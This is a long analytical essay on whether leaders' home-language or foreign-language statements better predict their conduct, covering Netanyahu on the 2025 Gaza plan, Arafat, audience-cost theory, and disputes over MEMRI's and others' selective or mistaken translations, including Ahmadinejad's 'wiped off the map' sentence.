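The fullest comparison comes from 29 September 2025, when Netanyahu spoke in both English and Hebrew, within hours, about President Donald Trump's new 20-point plan to end the war in Gaza. Standing beside Trump at the White House, he said in English that he supported the plan. According to the transcript in JNS's *Full text* (2025), he described the first step as "a modest withdrawal", after which Hamas would release all its hostages within 72 hours. He said Israel would then withdraw further as Hamas disarmed, but would stay in a security perimeter for the foreseeable future.

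That night he released a video in Hebrew. In the translation by Israel National News, he said the whole world was now pressing Hamas to free the hostages "while the IDF [Israel's army] remains in most of the Gaza Strip." Asked whether he had agreed to a Palestinian state, he answered, "Absolutely not, and it's not in the agreement either."

Critics concluded that he had gone back on his word within hours. TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, presented the video as his first attempt to undermine the plan. The opposition leader Yair Lapid said Netanyahu says "yes" to the cameras in Washington and "but" when he gets home. Middle East Eye's *Netanyahu says Israeli forces will not be leaving Gaza amid domestic backlash* (2025) compares the video with the text of the plan, under which Israeli forces would hand over territory in stages until they had left all of Gaza except a security perimeter.

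Netanyahu's Hebrew looks less like a reversal, though, when compared with his own English. In both versions, the army is still in most of Gaza when the hostages are released. The Hebrew leaves out the later withdrawals, which was useful for Netanyahu because his finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, was already attacking the plan. Middle East Eye's headline goes further than the words it quotes, because saying the army "remains in most of the Strip" during a hostage release is not a promise never to leave.

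The two versions agree on statehood. At the White House he had also said, in English, that recognising a Palestinian state would reward terrorists and endanger Israel's existence. Three days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the idea was "sheer madness" (DW, 2025). But his position in both languages conflicts with the plan he said he supported. Under the plan, conditions might exist for "a credible pathway to Palestinian self-determination and statehood" after reforms to the Palestinian Authority. His claim that a state was "not in the agreement" is true only in that the plan did not commit anyone to creating one.

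His allies gave several explanations for why he accepted the plan. In JNS's *Netanyahu touts ‘historic’ Washington visit as Israeli leaders react* (2025), the Likud lawmaker Tally Gotliv said she had no doubt that he agreed to get the hostages back. Her colleague Moshe Saada expected Hamas to refuse terms it could not meet, which would give Israel a green light to keep fighting. In Israel Hayom's *Hamas has yet to agree to the Gaza plan* (2025), a Likud official said the task was to convince ministers that the ambiguous wording on statehood was only rhetoric to buy time.

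The official's account doesn't settle which version Netanyahu meant, because an official who needs to calm right-wing ministers would say this whether or not it was true. The ministers could also read the plan for themselves. One Likud lawmaker, Amit Halevi, thought it effectively paved the way for a Palestinian state, whatever the prime minister said in Hebrew.

### Why words at home might bind a leader

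Many people would settle such cases by trusting the home-language version, as the Israeli historian Yehoshua Porat did with Arafat. According to a December 2001 JTA report, Porat argued that anyone who followed Arafat in Arabic had no illusions about his hostility to Israel, and that the Israeli left had misjudged him because most of its leaders did not know the language. This plausibly explains how people missed the Arabic speeches, but it does not show that Arafat was being honest in them.

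A better argument for trusting what leaders say at home doesn't depend on their being sincere. The Israeli scholar Yehoshafat Harkabi wrote in 1972 that public declarations by Arab leaders matter because they create commitments and lead people to expect action. The political scientist James Fearon published the best-known version of the general idea in 1994. In his model of an international crisis, a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support he needs at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. The higher this cost, the less likely the leader is to back down, and the more seriously an opponent should take the threat. Fearon thought democracies had an advantage here because voters can punish their leaders.

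A simplified version shows how this might apply to two languages. Let $a$ be what a leader loses by breaking a public promise and $b$ what the leader would gain by breaking it when the time comes. The leader keeps the promise if

$$a \ge b.$$

Suppose nobody knows $b$ in advance, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. A leader loses 6 by breaking a promise made to voters and 2 by breaking one made to foreigners. The leader will then keep the first promise 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time. An outsider should therefore give more weight to the promise made at home, whether or not the leader meant either one.

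This extends Fearon's argument, which was about threats between states, and it holds only if each audience cares solely about what the leader told it directly. Bennett's reaction in November 2015 shows how easily that condition fails, because Netanyahu's remark, made in English in Washington, caused him political trouble in Jerusalem within a day. Leaders can also keep $a$ low by being vague, since a phrase like "I suppose that is possible" is easy to abandon in any language. The political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders tend to avoid clear commitments for this reason, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader has been consistent.

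In *When Arab Politicians’ Shouts and Whispers Contradict* (2023), Pipes makes the broadest case that public words are a better guide to policy than private ones. He collects examples of Arab leaders who attacked Israel in speeches but sounded moderate in private with Western officials. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser, for instance, told Western diplomats that he was ready to negotiate with Israel, but publicly rejected any compromise and went to war. Pipes also cites a case in which most American analysts thought the private words revealed the real policy, after leaked cables showed in 2010 that several Arab leaders had privately urged the United States to attack Iran's nuclear facilities.

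Pipes's rule has exceptions that make it hard to test. In 1967, three days after Nasser accepted a UN resolution that called for a lasting peace, he told his generals to ignore anything he said in public about a peaceful solution. Pipes trusts these harsher private words because he thinks Arab leaders tend to tell the truth when they speak privately to their own side. In practice, Pipes comes close to believing whichever version is more hostile. Anwar Sadat, Nasser's successor, is a problem for that approach. According to the Israeli minister Moshe Dayan, Sadat often said in private that he opposed a Palestinian state, though he supported one publicly. In 1979 Sadat signed a peace treaty with Israel that did not create a Palestinian state.

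Pipes also cites the Arafat count as evidence that "what is said in Arabic counts more than in English". The count cannot support that claim, because Pipes and Stillman recorded what Arafat said to each audience but never compared either set of statements with what Arafat then did.

### Judging leaders by what they do

The other view is that leaders perform for both audiences, and that observers should look at conduct. Abdelraouf al-Rawabdeh, a former prime minister of Jordan, described this openly in 2013. When a voter asked what he thought of America, he called it an enemy state if he was answering as a candidate and a friend if he was answering as a politician. "I say that America is an enemy in order to appease you," he explained, and a friend "in order to get you food". Pipes quotes this to explain why public and private words differ, but it counts against his rule, because Jordan's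 conduct matched the friendly answer rather than the one for voters: it went on taking American aid.

Arafat also sent conflicting messages within Arabic, so assuming that he was sincere in Arabic doesn't settle which message he meant. On 16 December 2001, during the second Palestinian uprising, he called on Palestinian television for an end to violence, as his critics had long demanded he do in Arabic. Two days later, also in Arabic, he told visitors from Jerusalem that they stood on the front line of battle, and quoted a saying that one martyr in Jerusalem is worth 70 elsewhere. He later told the newspaper Haaretz that people had misinterpreted him, since Muslims commonly honour martyrs on holidays.

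The JTA reporter doubted that Arafat was trying to fool people who knew no Arabic, and thought he said whatever would please the listeners in front of him. The Palestinian scholar Yezid Sayigh had similarly described his conduct during the uprising as improvised and short-term, without a strategy. If they were right, Arafat's statements in either language probably don't show what he really believed.

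His actions that month were more informative than his speeches. Palestinian security forces confronted Hamas violently, and Hamas agreed to suspend suicide attacks inside Israel and mortar fire at settlements. It was the first time in five years that the Palestinian Authority had imposed its will on the group. The reporter suggested that the warlike speech may have given Arafat the standing to act against other Palestinians. If so, the speech helped him carry out a conciliatory policy, and someone who read only the speech would have predicted the opposite. But a leader's actions can also conflict with each other. In January 2002 Israel seized the *Karine A*, a ship full of weapons that it said were bound for the Palestinian Authority.

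Benny Gantz, Israel's outgoing defence minister, also cited Netanyahu's actions when he criticised him in late 2022. In Ynet News' *Gantz says Netanyahu's responsibilities change when speaking English and Hebrew*, he says Netanyahu promises in English not to harm minority rights while acting in Hebrew to let parliament bypass the courts that protect them. Gantz was a political rival, but he was at least comparing a promise with a bill rather than one interview with another.

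The Gaza plan offers a similar test. After the ceasefire of October 2025, the Israeli army pulled back but kept slightly more than half of the territory. This fitted both the "modest withdrawal" that Netanyahu had announced in English and the Hebrew assurance that the army would stay in most of the Strip. In August 2026 he rejected a later, 15-point plan from Trump. *Netanyahu rejects Trump's Gaza Peace Plan, demands Hamas disarm first* (Rosman, 2026) reports that he told his ministers Israeli forces would not withdraw until Hamas was "genuinely disarmed". L'Unione Sarda's *Netanyahu rejects Trump's plan* reports that he also said there would be no Palestinian state while he is prime minister.

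Someone who had read only the Hebrew from 2015 and 2025 would have predicted all this fairly well. Someone who had listened closely to Netanyahu's English remarks at the White House would have done about as well, because he had made further withdrawals depend on disarmament and had spoken against a Palestinian state. It would have surprised people who heard only "I support your plan." The prediction from the Hebrew was also an easy one, since for decades anyone who predicted that no Palestinian state would appear in the next few years has been right. The rejection was partly a performance too. A correspondent in DW's *Netanyahu says no to Gaza peace plan* (2026) took it as a message to his own constituency, and an election was less than three months away.

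Israelis do not all treat the Hebrew version as the real one. After Netanyahu addressed the UN in English in September 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu’s UN speech impressed Israelis but left questions at home* reported that a friend of the writer wished he would explain his vision to Israelis in Hebrew too, and the writer agreed. The friend enjoyed his speeches but had made clear beforehand that her enjoyment had little to do with whether she believed him.

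Conduct is therefore the better guide to what a leader intends, but people deciding whether to sign an agreement often can't wait to see it. They should give more weight to a specific promise that would be damaging to break than to a vague one, and leaders probably make more of those specific promises at home. But sometimes speaking is the conduct that matters. In 1993 Arafat had promised to call on Palestinians to reject violence, and condemning bombings to Israeli and Western journalists did not fulfill that promise. If the count is even roughly right, he broke it, whatever he privately thought about the bombings.

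## MEMRI and the argument over selective translation

Counts like Pipes and Stillman's are rare because someone has to collect, translate and sort hundreds of statements. Since the late 1990s, English-speaking politicians and reporters have instead relied on the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), a non-profit based in Washington, for many of their quotations from Arabic media.

MEMRI's president, Yigal Carmon, began with the same suspicion as Arafat's critics. In Jewish Journal's *From Their Lips to Our Ears* (2002), he says that Arabs live in two worlds, and that those who deal with the West speak "a different language, literally and figuratively". Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, MEMRI publicised an interview for an Arab audience in which the imam of New York's Islamic Cultural Center blamed Jews for the attacks. According to Carmon, American journalists had until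 then thought the imam a reliable and benign source.

The long argument about MEMRI is mostly about how typical such finds are, and less often about whether the English is right.

### Founders, money and readers

Carmon was a colonel in Israeli military intelligence and then advised two prime ministers on counter-terrorism. He was also deputy head of the Israeli team that negotiated with Syria in 1991 and 1992, according to *Yigal Carmon* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2016), a biography in a congressional committee's files. Most accounts name the political scientist Meyrav Wurmser as MEMRI's co-founder, but Carmon calls himself the sole founder in Cardinale's interview *Yigal Carmon* (2007).

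In early 2002 MEMRI had a budget of $1.3 million, and its main funder was a Los Angeles philanthropist who wanted to stay anonymous. For the year to June 2021, its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* reported revenue of $9.2 million, including about $8.1 million from contributions and grants and $1.1 million from subscriptions. MEMRI had 27 employees but spent more on outside translation and research ($3.6 million) than on its whole payroll. One of the translation contractors it listed was Yesodot Shalom, at an address in Jerusalem.

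In the same filing, MEMRI says it sends about 20 reports a week to more than 100,000 email subscribers. It names the US Departments of Defense and State, the FBI, and more than 100 American universities among its users. Newspaper columnists often quote it. Haaretz reported in 2012 that Israeli intelligence agencies had cut back their own monitoring of Palestinian media because MEMRI and a similar group, Palestinian Media Watch, were covering it. Private groups had thus taken over some of the monitoring that governments did themselves in the days of FBIS.

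### From a newspaper to an inbox

MEMRI's staff follow newspapers, television, sermons, schoolbooks and social media in Arabic, Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Russian. Their projects cover set subjects, such as jihad and terrorism, antisemitism, Iran, and reform in the Muslim world. MEMRI translates an article or extract into English, adds a title and often an introduction, then emails the result to subscribers and posts it online. Most of the material is free, but readers must pay for the terrorism monitor.

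The choice of projects must influence which items the staff pick, because an antisemitic sermon fits one of the projects and a sermon about charity doesn't. Carmon has often described MEMRI's subjects in interviews, but this doesn't explain how the staff choose between two articles on the same subject. In The Jerusalem Post's *Impacting the collective global MEMRI*, from about 2009, he says that 50 staff had translated and analysed 10,905 papers in the past year, but not how many they had looked at to find them.

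One of MEMRI's aims conflicts with giving a representative picture. Carmon told Cardinale that it exists partly to amplify reformists and liberal democrats. That may well be a good thing, but an organisation that deliberately amplifies some voices cannot also "mirror the Arab world", as he described its goal in 2002. His view of the material also seems to have shifted. In 2002 he called the coverage "absolutely balanced" and said it looked negative because the Arab press printed so little that was positive. Five years later he said MEMRI focused on reformist voices because most people in the region were not drawn to extremism. Both statements could be true, since a press can be more extreme than its readers, but in that case anyone who judged the readers by MEMRI's 2002 newspaper translations would have been badly misled.

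### Whitaker against Carmon

In August 2002 Brian Whitaker, the Guardian's Middle East editor, published an article called "Selective Memri". *MEMRI news translation site* (Parkinson, 2003) later reprinted it for a mailing list of Arabic specialists. Whitaker called MEMRI's translations high-quality and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody disputed their general accuracy. He objected that the stories MEMRI chose either "reflect badly on the character of Arabs" or served Israel's political agenda. He feared that members of Congress who knew no Arabic would think extreme articles were typical and blame Arab governments for them.

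MEMRI's secrecy also bothered Whitaker. Its website gave no names or office address, and an old version of the site showed that three of six listed staff had worked for Israeli intelligence. The site also promised translations from Hebrew. Whitaker couldn't remember receiving any, but MEMRI had sent out at least two columns from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in September and October 2001. One argued that American policy in the Middle East had not caused the 11 September attacks, and the other criticised the Israeli left for refusing to admit that the Oslo peace process had failed. These choices support Whitaker's charge of bias better than sending no Hebrew translations would have. By 2021 MEMRI no longer listed Hebrew among its source languages.

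Some of Whitaker's examples concerned labels. A columnist in the Saudi newspaper *al-Riyadh* had written that Jews use children's blood in pastries for the festival of Purim, and MEMRI called *al-Riyadh* a "government newspaper". Whitaker objected that the paper was privately owned, so the label implied official approval that the article did not have. He was right to distinguish the columnist from the government, although private ownership did not make a Saudi newspaper independent. The editor apologised and sacked the columnist.

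In another of Whitaker's examples, MEMRI had translated an Iraqi doctor's claim that Saddam Hussein ordered deserters' ears cut off. Whitaker warned that the doctor belonged to an American-backed exile group and had first made the claim while seeking asylum. Nine days later the Guardian printed a correction saying that the doctor had left that group and that other evidence supported what he said about the orders. MEMRI had left out useful background about its source, but the story was apparently true.

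Carmon replied on the Guardian's website. The two men then argued by email, and the newspaper published the exchange in January 2003. Carmon said that MEMRI had never claimed to represent the Arabic media as a whole, and that its translations reflected "general trends which are widespread and topical". He had asked Whitaker to name trends or views that MEMRI had missed, and he complained that he got insults instead of evidence.

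Whitaker did identify one error by MEMRI, from November 2000. An Egyptian magazine had asked the Grand Mufti of Jerusalem how he dealt with the Jews "besieging" the al-Aqsa mosque. MEMRI translated the question as how he felt about the Jews. It also cut the first part of the mufti's reply and joined the rest to his answer to the next question. Carmon admitted the mistake in the question but defended joining the answers, saying they were about the same subject. He added that it was perhaps reassuring that Whitaker had to go back so far to find a mistake.

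The mistake was serious because it turned remarks about people around a mosque into remarks about a whole people. But we can infer little from it about how often MEMRI made mistakes without knowing how many translations Whitaker had checked. Carmon's challenge to name a missing trend was also a poor test, because MEMRI could pass it by translating one article from each trend, even if one trend filled the newspapers and another appeared twice a year. Whitaker thought the bias "should be obvious" to regular readers of Arabic newspapers. It may well be, but a senator who can't read those newspapers has to rely on either their word or Carmon's.

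### A withdrawn charge and a threatened lawsuit

In December 2002 a writer for CounterPunch, a left-wing American magazine, accused MEMRI of deliberately mistranslating articles that opposed Israel's occupation. The writer later withdrew the accusation and apologised, but still maintained that MEMRI published selective excerpts, out of context, in ways that could make opponents of the occupation look like religious extremists or antisemites.

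The writer deserves credit for the correction but gave a weak reason for it, which was that nobody had disputed the technical accuracy of the translations. That doesn't mean anybody had checked them. The writer also sent readers to Whitaker's article, which makes a similar concession, so one critic may have been relying on the other.

Juan Cole, a historian of the Middle East at the University of Michigan, had a more heated dispute with MEMRI in 2004, when Carmon threatened to sue him. Cole accused MEMRI of cherry-picking the most extreme articles from a press that serves 300 million people. He wrote that more than once he had looked up a bigoted article that MEMRI had translated and found moderate ones, arguing for tolerance, on the same opinion page. This is better evidence than a general impression, because anyone can compare the article MEMRI chose with the others on the page. But "more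 than once" might mean twice. To show a pattern, Cole would have needed to check the opinion pages for a few dozen randomly chosen translations.

He also wanted to know who paid for MEMRI's work in Jerusalem. In Cole's *More on MEMRI*, a reader reports that MEMRI's Hebrew website was registered to Yesodot Shalom, at the address in the 2021 tax filing. So the connection was real, and MEMRI now declares it as an ordinary translation contract.

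Cole published a letter from Norbert Mattes, editor of the small German journal *Inamo*, who had received a similar threat. *Inamo* had printed Whitaker's article in German, followed by several pieces of its own. In January 2003 Carmon's lawyer demanded that it retract 12 points or face a claim for €50,000. Mattes disputed six of them and admitted errors on two. He could not afford to go to court, so he settled and printed Carmon's reply in full. This is only Mattes's account. If it is accurate, Carmon had some real errors to complain about, but Mattes also settled over points he thought he could defend.

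### A girl, a mouse and a few words of Arabic

In spring 2007 a children's programme on Hamas's television channel featured Farfour, a giant black-and-white rodent resembling Mickey Mouse. Truthdig's *Hamas Targets Kids With Islamist Mickey Mouse* reports that the programme outraged both Israel and Fatah, Hamas's Palestinian rival. Beckett's *Mickey Mouse hates Jews* (2007) reports that Palestinian Media Watch also circulated footage, and that the Palestinian information minister called the programme "a mistaken approach".

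In MEMRI's clip, Farfour asks a young girl what she will do for the sake of al-Aqsa. He mimes firing a rifle and says "I'll shoot", apparently to prompt her. Whitaker wrote in the Guardian about her answers, and Global Voices' *Arabeyes* reproduces his version alongside those of several Arab bloggers.

| The girl's answer | Arabic, as Whitaker heard it | MEMRI's English | Whitaker's English |
|---|---|---|---|
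| To the first question | – | "I'll shoot" | "I'm going to draw a picture" |
| When Farfour asks what they are going to do | *bidna nqawim* | "We want to fight" | "We're going to resist", or "We want to resist" |
| When he asks what comes next | *bitokhoona al-yahood* | "We will annihilate the Jews" | "The Jews are shooting us", or "The Jews will shoot us" |

MEMRI's first line could be an honest mistake, since Farfour had just said the same words. The second is defensible. The Arabic verb means "resist", but Hamas calls itself a resistance movement and has never meant only peaceful protest by the word. "Fight" is still a poor choice, because the girl didn't say whether she meant violence.

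The third line caused the scandal. Glenn Beck, then a CNN presenter, planned to play the clip on his radio programme, but his producer stopped him because CNN's Arabic department had found "massive problems" with the translation. CNN also took the video off the air. Beck then invited Carmon onto the programme, and Carmon described a phone call with Octavia Nasr, one of CNN's Arabic speakers, who had heard "The Jews are shooting at us". According to Tynes in *MEMRI*, Carmon told her that even someone with no Arabic could hear that "Jews" came at the end, so the sentence had to be about something done *to* the Jews.

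Carmon was right that "the Jews" comes last. His argument would work in English, but it fails in Arabic, where the subject often follows the verb. In *bitokhoona al-yahood*, the ending *-na* means "us", so the verb already has its object and "the Jews" are the ones shooting.

The recording is poor, so it matters what other listeners heard. Whitaker and a number of native speakers each played it several times, and none of them heard a word that could mean "annihilate". Tynes, a native speaker who translates professionally, also heard "The Jews are shooting at us". A blogger from CNN's Arabic department agreed. Most of these people probably knew about the dispute before they listened, which could have influenced what they heard. A cleaner test would play the clip to Arabic speakers who had read neither version. MEMRI's rendering is still very likely wrong, because it depends on a verb that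 nobody else reported hearing.

In the final exchange, the girl says that she, or "we", will become martyrs. Whitaker reports that MEMRI presented this as talk of becoming a suicide bomber. The Arabic word for martyr also covers people who die without attacking anyone, but the girl had just watched a mouse mime a rifle, so she may not have meant it in that sense.

Whitaker thought the errors looked political. All three make the girl sound more violent, but three random errors would all point the same way a quarter of the time. A translator who expects violence from Hamas may also hear it in a bad recording without meaning to deceive. Nor did MEMRI always choose the harshest wording. Its translation of Iranian president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2005 sentence about Israel was milder than the famous one. Carmon's reaction is more troubling than the original mistake, because he defended the worst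 line after an Arabic speaker had explained what was wrong with it.

A correct translation would still have shown an adult in a costume coaxing a small child towards guns and martyrdom. Tynes found the programme "extremely off-putting" and also thought MEMRI had mistranslated it. Whitaker concluded that news organisations should check everything from MEMRI against the Arabic. This is good advice for any translation that an interested party supplies free, and CNN did not always follow it. In 2023, during the war in Gaza, it broadcast an Israeli army spokesman's claim that a paper on a hospital wall was a list of terrorists guarding hostages. The Center for Journalism Ethics at the University of Wisconsin points out that the Arabic words were the days of the week.

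### Twenty hostile articles, out of how many?

Suppose a translation service publishes 25 articles from a country's newspapers in one month, and 20 of them are hostile to Jews. The newspapers might have printed 1,000 articles that month, of which only those 20 were hostile, or they might have printed only the 25 that were translated.

Hostile articles make up 2% of the first press and 80% of the second, but foreign readers get exactly the same 25 translations. They could hire the best Arabist in the world to check every sentence and still not know which country they were reading about. For the first country, the arithmetic is

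$$\underbrace{\frac{20}{5}}_{\text{what readers see}} = \underbrace{\frac{20}{980}}_{\text{what the press printed}} \times \underbrace{\frac{20/20}{5/980}}_{\text{preference for hostile articles}}.$$

The last fraction equals 196 in the first country, because the service was 196 times as likely to translate a hostile article as any other. In the second country it equals 1. Readers see only the 20 and the 5, so they can't work out how hostile each country's press is unless the service tells them how it chose the articles.

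Publishing more translations doesn't solve this. The journalist John Lloyd argued in 2003 that the range of MEMRI's material weakened the charge that it picked the worst. But suppose, as a rough guess, that 200 Arabic newspapers each print 30 articles a day. That makes about 2.2 million articles a year, and the 10,905 papers that Carmon mentioned would be about 0.5% of them. An archive that size could be almost entirely hostile or almost entirely liberal, depending on what its staff looked for. One of the Arabic specialists on Parkinson's list pointed out in MEMRI's defence that it uses mainstream newspapers such as *al-Hayat*. That doesn't settle much, because mainstream newspapers also print unusual articles.

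Some translated statements matter even if they aren't typical. On 24 October 2023 Ghazi Hamad, a member of Hamas's political bureau, said on Lebanese television that the group would repeat its attack of 7 October again and again. The Wall Street Journal's *When Terrorists Talk, They Listen* credits MEMRI with making this known in English. For anyone weighing a ceasefire, a senior official's promise to attack again is important even if he gave a hundred unremarkable interviews that month. Rare articles can matter too. If a government controls its newspapers, it is worrying for even 2% of their articles to call for murder.

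Looking for the worst material also makes sense for someone who wants to embarrass editors into behaving better, as *al-Riyadh*'s sacking of the columnist shows. Carmon predicted in 2002 that Arabic media would have to change once Western newspapers began quoting them.

Selected translations become a problem when someone uses them to generalize about the source they came from. In April 2002 Carmon told a congressional committee that the "overwhelming majority" of guests and callers on the television channel Al Jazeera were typically anti-American and antisemitic. To support that claim about proportions, he would have needed a count of the guests and callers in a fair sample of programmes. A collection of MEMRI's clips could not replace that count.

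Nobody, including MEMRI and its critics, seems to have published such a count or measured MEMRI's error rate in more than 20 years. This is a little surprising, because both would be fairly easy to do. For the count, a researcher could draw 50 articles at random from newspapers that MEMRI uses and have two Arabic readers classify them without knowing which ones MEMRI had translated. About 40 of the 50 would be hostile if 80% of the press were, and about one if 2% were. The real figure is probably between these, so a good study would need a few hundred articles. To measure accuracy, the researcher could draw translations at random from MEMRI's archive and check them against the originals.

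### Titles, brackets and borrowed quotations

Translation scholars have instead studied MEMRI's framing, meaning the ways a presenter guides readers towards one interpretation of a text. Mona Baker (*Translation and Conflict*, 2006) developed this approach. A translator can frame a text without altering a sentence, by choosing which passages to include, giving them a new title, labelling the speaker or writing an introduction. In a 2009 doctoral thesis, S. Al-Sharif applied the approach to MEMRI's material on Palestinian women and found that it used such devices to present them as terrorists. The novelist Halim Barakat had made a similar complaint about his own work. He said that MEMRI had given his essay on Zionism the title "Jews Have Lost Their Humanity". He also said that it had replaced "Zionism" with "Jews" or "Judaism" in the text, which would be mistranslation rather than framing.

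The most detailed examples concern Palestinian Media Watch (PMW), an Israeli group whose head, Itamar Marcus, had been Carmon's partner in an earlier monitoring organisation. PMW concentrates on Palestinian society and says it helped persuade several governments to cut funding to the Palestinian Authority. In *The 2014 Israel-Gaza War and the Role of Translation in the Re-narration*, Ateeri (2024) traced most of the Arabic originals behind a group of PMW's publications from that war and compared them with the English.

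One original was a newspaper column by Adli Sadiq, a Palestinian ambassador. He drew on a chapter of the Quran about early Christians whose persecutors burned them alive in a ditch, and compared their suffering to that of Palestinians in Gaza. PMW translated a few scattered sentences and ran them together as one paragraph, with dots to mark the cuts. It added "Israelis" in square brackets after insults such as "savages", although the column used neither "Israelis" nor "Jews". It also put "Muslims" in brackets after "believers", when the believers in the column were Christians. It gave the paragraph a new title, which presented the insults as coming from the Palestinian Authority's official daily.

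Some of these changes are worse than others. The column was about Gaza during a war with Israel, so readers of the Arabic would have had little doubt who the savages were. Attributing the insults to the official daily was misleading because the column was a signed opinion piece, though an ambassador is not just a private citizen. The bracketed text about Muslims is wrong. Together with the other cuts, it made a Muslim writer's sympathy for persecuted Christians look like an old grudge between the two religions.

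PMW also accused the Palestinian leadership of desecrating the memory of the Holocaust "actively" and "repeatedly". The report quoted Palestinians who compared Israel's conduct to the Nazis', then added a boxed quotation from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, about people who exploit Holocaust terms. Yad Vashem's full statement did not mention Palestinian discourse. PMW also left out that the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, had declared only months earlier that the Holocaust was the most heinous crime against humanity of the modern era. Neither the boxed quotation nor the omission required a mistranslation. Readers needed Abbas's declaration to judge what the leadership "repeatedly" said, though it doesn't cancel the offensive comparisons.

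Ateeri's study has a similar weakness to the one she finds in PMW. She describes a handful of publications without reporting how many she examined or how many had no problems, and she openly sympathizes with the Palestinian side. Her examples show that PMW sometimes presents texts misleadingly, but not how often.

### Volunteers who translated Chinese nationalists

The same argument arose over translations from Chinese in 2022. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, anonymous volunteers began posting English translations of Chinese social media comments and news reports that supported the war. They called their work the Great Translation Movement and published mostly on Twitter. They wanted foreigners to see the nationalism that Chinese people read every day and that Beijing's foreign-language media left out.

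Chinese state media, including the newspaper Global Times, accused the volunteers of picking extreme remarks by a few internet users and presenting them as the views of the whole country. Whitaker made the same objection, though this time it came from a government instead of a critic of one. It was fair as a point about public opinion, because a few hundred ugly comments are a tiny sample of what hundreds of millions of people write online. The volunteers didn't select comments at random, and the most shocking ones were always likely to spread furthest.

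Their defenders pointed out that many of the comments had thousands of likes, and that Chinese censors, who quickly delete posts they dislike, had left them up. The likes help a little because they show that other people agreed with the writer. The government evidently tolerated these opinions, but its censorship makes public opinion harder to judge. Censors had removed many posts that criticised the war, so even a random sample of what remained would have made Chinese opinion look more warlike than it was. Translations from state newspapers avoid much of this problem. The Communist Party is responsible for what those newspapers print, so a foreign reader could reasonably hold Beijing to a People's Daily editorial, but not to a stranger's comment under a video.

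## Ahmadinejad's sentence about Israel: what a translation dispute can settle

The best-known sentence of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's presidency set off a dispute about what he had said, and then about what he had meant. On 26 October 2005, less than three months after he became president of Iran, he spoke to students at a conference in Tehran called The World without Zionism. News agencies reported in English that he wanted Israel "wiped off the map". Juan Cole, the historian who had clashed with MEMRI the year before, objected that the Persian contained no such phrase.

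### Ten words of Persian

Ahmadinejad was quoting Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, and he called Khomeini's statement very wise. Writers on opposite sides print the same Persian, apart from the spelling. Norouzi (2007), in *Wiped off the Map*, treats the English quotation as a dangerous rumour, while Teitelbaum (2008), in *What Iranian Leaders Really Say about Doing Away with Israel*, accuses Ahmadinejad of inciting genocide. Word by word, the sentence runs:

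| *in* | *rezhim-e* | *eshghalgar-e* | *Qods* | *bayad* | *az* | *safhe-ye* | *ruzegar* | *mahv* | *shavad* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | regime | occupying | Jerusalem | must | from | page of | time | erased | become |

Ahmadinejad's sentence does not contain *naghshe*, the Persian word for "map". Ethan Bronner, then deputy foreign editor of The New York Times, traced how "map" got into the translation after readers complained about the paper's version. He told On the Media's *Fighting Words* that he had at first thought a correction might be necessary. His June 2006 article, reposted by Middle East Forum as *Just How Far Did They Go*, reports that Khomeini's original phrase was *sahne-ye ruzegar*, the scene or stage of time. According to Ahmad Zeidabadi, a political scientist in Tehran, "map" seems to have caught on in the early days of the revolution as the best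 available meaning for a vague metaphor. Ahmadinejad slightly misquoted Khomeini, saying *safhe* (page) instead of *sahne* (scene), but nobody noticed and the news agencies used "map" again.

Zeidabadi added that hard-liners had since used a Persian slogan saying that Israel must be wiped off the "geographical map". Four days after the speech, Hossein Shariatmadari, the editor of the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, called for the obliteration of the Zionist regime from "the political map of the world". Cole was right about this sentence of Ahmadinejad's but wrong to tell Bronner that no such idiom exists in Persian.

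Two bilingual Iranians told Bronner that "wipe off" or "wipe away" was more accurate than Cole's "vanish", because the Persian verb is active and transitive. That description doesn't fit the sentence. *Shavad* comes from *shodan*, "to become", and with *mahv* it means "be erased" or "vanish". An active version would use *kardan*, "to do", and have someone doing the erasing. The two may still have been right to prefer "wipe", since *mahv* suggests rubbing something out, while things can vanish by themselves. But the grammar doesn't show who is supposed to do the erasing.

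The American Interest (2012) makes a different point about grammar, that *bayad* ("must") commands action and cannot be a passive prediction. This rules out reading the sentence as a forecast. But Cole's translation also says "must", and a person who says that a dictator must go has not promised to remove him.

Some of the people arguing over the Persian were discussing the wrong sentence. In an April 2006 message that Christopher Hitchens quoted in Slate, Cole gave Khomeini's words as *ehtelal bayad az bayn berad*, "the Occupation regime must end", which is not what Ahmadinejad had said. Hitchens mocked Cole's Persian, then presented a different statement by Khomeini as the original, in which Khomeini described Israel's destruction as a duty for all Muslim governments.

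### The English versions side by side

The harshest well-known English wording came from Iran. Norouzi traced "wiped off the map" to English releases by IRNA, the state news agency, which used other wordings in other reports of the same conference. Fathi (2005) translated *Text of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's Speech* for The New York Times from a Persian text that an Iranian student news agency had posted online. MEMRI's wording reappears in the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *Ahmadinejad, Iran, and Holocaust Manipulation*. Cole urged his readers to send his own translation to editors, and Middle East Forum's *Was Wiping Israel off the Map a Misquote?* quotes it with disapproval.

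| Version | English | Compared with the Persian |
|---|---|---|
| IRNA, some releases | "wiped off the map" | Adds a map and loses the reference to time |
| IRNA, other releases | "must be eliminated from the surface of earth" | Keeps the regime but turns time into a place |
| The New York Times | "the occupying regime must be wiped off the map" | Keeps the regime, drops Jerusalem, adds a map |
| MEMRI | "must be eliminated from the pages of history" | Keeps the regime and the metaphor, with a slightly harder verb |
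| Cole | "must vanish from the page of time" | Keeps the regime and the metaphor, with a softer verb |

The word "map" matters because the English idiom suggests a physical place, and people use it for towns flattened by bombs. A page of time suggests history, which fits the passage, since Ahmadinejad had just listed governments that once looked permanent. On this point, the translation by MEMRI, whose critics accused it of making Muslims sound worse, was closer to the Persian than those of the Times and the Iranian state.

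Teitelbaum's translation, "must be erased from the page of time", is probably the best, and it differs from Cole's mainly in the verb. So two people can agree on how to translate nearly every word of the sentence and still disagree about whether it was a call for genocide.

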